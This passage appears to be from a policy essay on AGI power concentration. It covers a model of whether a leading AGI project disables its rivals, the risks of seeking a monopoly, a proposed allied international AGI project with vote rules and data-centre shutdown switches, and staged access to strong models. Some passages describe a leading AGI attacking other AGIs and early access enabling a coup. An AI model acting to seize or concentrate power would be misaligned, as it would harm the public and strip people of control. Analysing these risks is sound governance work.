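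| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Chance that one AGI remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | nearly 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 25 | 30 | 3 | 32% |
| 35 | 30 | 3 | 97% |

A difference of 20 days raises the chance of a single AGI from near 0% to near 100%. The change is so abrupt because the examples assume the times vary by only a few days. With more realistic uncertainty, most of the probabilities would be closer to 50%.

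Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to take less time than either the defence or the lag between the leading project and its follower, which would favour a single AGI. Better defences or a shorter lag would favour several AGIs. More AGI projects would shorten the lag, because some would fall between those two. But they admit that more projects would also make it harder for people to agree not to build such systems, or to find and disable dangerous ones.

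In later versions of the model, the leader attacks only if it expects to gain. Suppose it values victory at 100 and leaving the other AGI alone at 60. If it values a failed attack at 50, it attacks whenever its chance of success is above 20 per cent, but if it values a failed attack at 0, the chance must be above 60 per cent. Severe punishment for a failed attack therefore makes it more likely that several AGIs survive.

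More AGIs also make attack less attractive, since the leader has to defeat every one of them. If it had an independent 92 per cent chance of beating each of five others, it would have only a 66 per cent chance of beating all five. An AGI that does not know whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself, because another may already be preparing an attack.

The model leaves out bargaining, treats the contest as a single encounter, and assumes that a completed defence works against everyone. These simplifications make it a poor guide to states, which can make deals and retaliate later. In the model, Fearon's argument that AI could not easily disarm a nuclear power corresponds to a very long attack time. If preparing such an attack took two years and preparing a defence took one, a four-month lead would not produce a monopoly, but it would be ample if the attack took only six weeks.

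### Having a monopoly and trying to get one

A stable monopoly might be safer than rivalry, but trying to create one could still raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that risk is 5 per cent under a stable monopoly and 15 per cent with several holders. One state tries to gain sole control, with an even chance of success, but the attempt first has a 10 per cent chance of provoking a catastrophic war. If there is no war, the risk is the average of 5 and 15 per cent, which is 10 per cent. The total risk of trying is therefore 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if the state doesn't try. With these numbers, the attempt reduces the risk only if the chance of provoking war is below about 5.6 per cent.

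Forethought suggests that China might respond to a single Western project by speeding up its own work, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop and use its lead to work on safety. It would then have run the risks of seeking a monopoly without getting the main benefit, which is time for that work.

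Rivals might feel threatened even by a leader that wasn't seeking sole control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice. The leader could promise to prevent this, but it would face the same commitment problem that makes preventive attack tempting.

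A monopoly that the main powers had agreed to would be much less provocative than one that a single state tried to win. It would need inspections, as any AI agreement would, and its members would have to trust whoever ran it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends a less ambitious course, in which the great powers remain separate but rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening to attack one another's projects.

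### Coalitions and joint projects

Forethought's note on an international project contains the most detailed of these proposals. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation for satellite communications. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would fund a common project and ban all other training runs above a set size. The project would split its encrypted weights among the founders, and leaders in every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres.

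The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision but would need at least five other founders to pass one. That requirement would be a check on an American president or chief executive who wanted the system for himself. The check would be weaker if the other founders depended on the United States for their defence and were afraid to vote against it.

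If only allies joined, China would be the main outsider. Non-members that did not train large models or attack the project would get a share of its profits, the right to buy access to some of its models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke these conditions would lose all trade in AI. Forethought thinks that some governments might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States pursued AGI alone. China would have the same options against a coalition. Smaller countries would be more likely to accept the money, or to run Chinese models whatever the coalition wanted.

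The draft treaty also invites China to join, which would make the coalition a joint project between the main rivals. That would remove the most dangerous outsider, but China might well refuse to be a junior member of an organisation that the United States largely controlled. The plan gives the United States a majority on the assumption that it would refuse to join with less influence. Even if China joined, private groups and uncooperative states would remain outside, and a member that left could use what it had learned to start a competing project.

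The proposal appears in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which presents most of its papers as closer to work in progress than to finished research. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what people intend. A slower intelligence explosion would also weaken the case for it, because the project would then have less need for a monopoly to gain time.

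### Restricting only the strongest systems

Staged access limits who can use the strongest models without merging the companies that build them. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes how a developer can first give a dangerous model to defenders, as in Project Glasswing, then sell it to customers it trusts, and release it to everyone only later, perhaps once stronger models exist. Leicht sees signs that the US government wants to make this practice a general rule.

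Even supporters of openness accept some limits of this kind. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) agrees that nobody should give unverified strangers a system that can help them make a pathogen. But it argues that the public should decide such trade-offs openly, and that the United States cannot beat China at centralisation because an authoritarian state is already organised for it.

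Staged access leaves out ordinary users, small companies and any government that the developer or Washington does not trust. Many would use an open-weight model instead, and some governments would try to build their own, as Canada and France talked of doing after the June order. Criminals can also attack those who don't have the model yet, so a small hospital outside the first group could be worse off than a large bank inside it. Developers could reduce this problem by fixing widely used software for everyone, or by letting security firms use the model on a hospital's behalf.

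The delay between stages would matter more if AI progress sped up. If research went ten times faster than today, a four-month delay would put the public as far behind as a delay of more than three years would now, and the few people with early access could gain an exclusive advantage that makes a coup easier. Forethought proposes sharing the strongest capabilities with several independent parties. Legislators' technical staff and outside auditors, for example, could test a new model at the same time as the executive branch, even if nobody else could use it for months.
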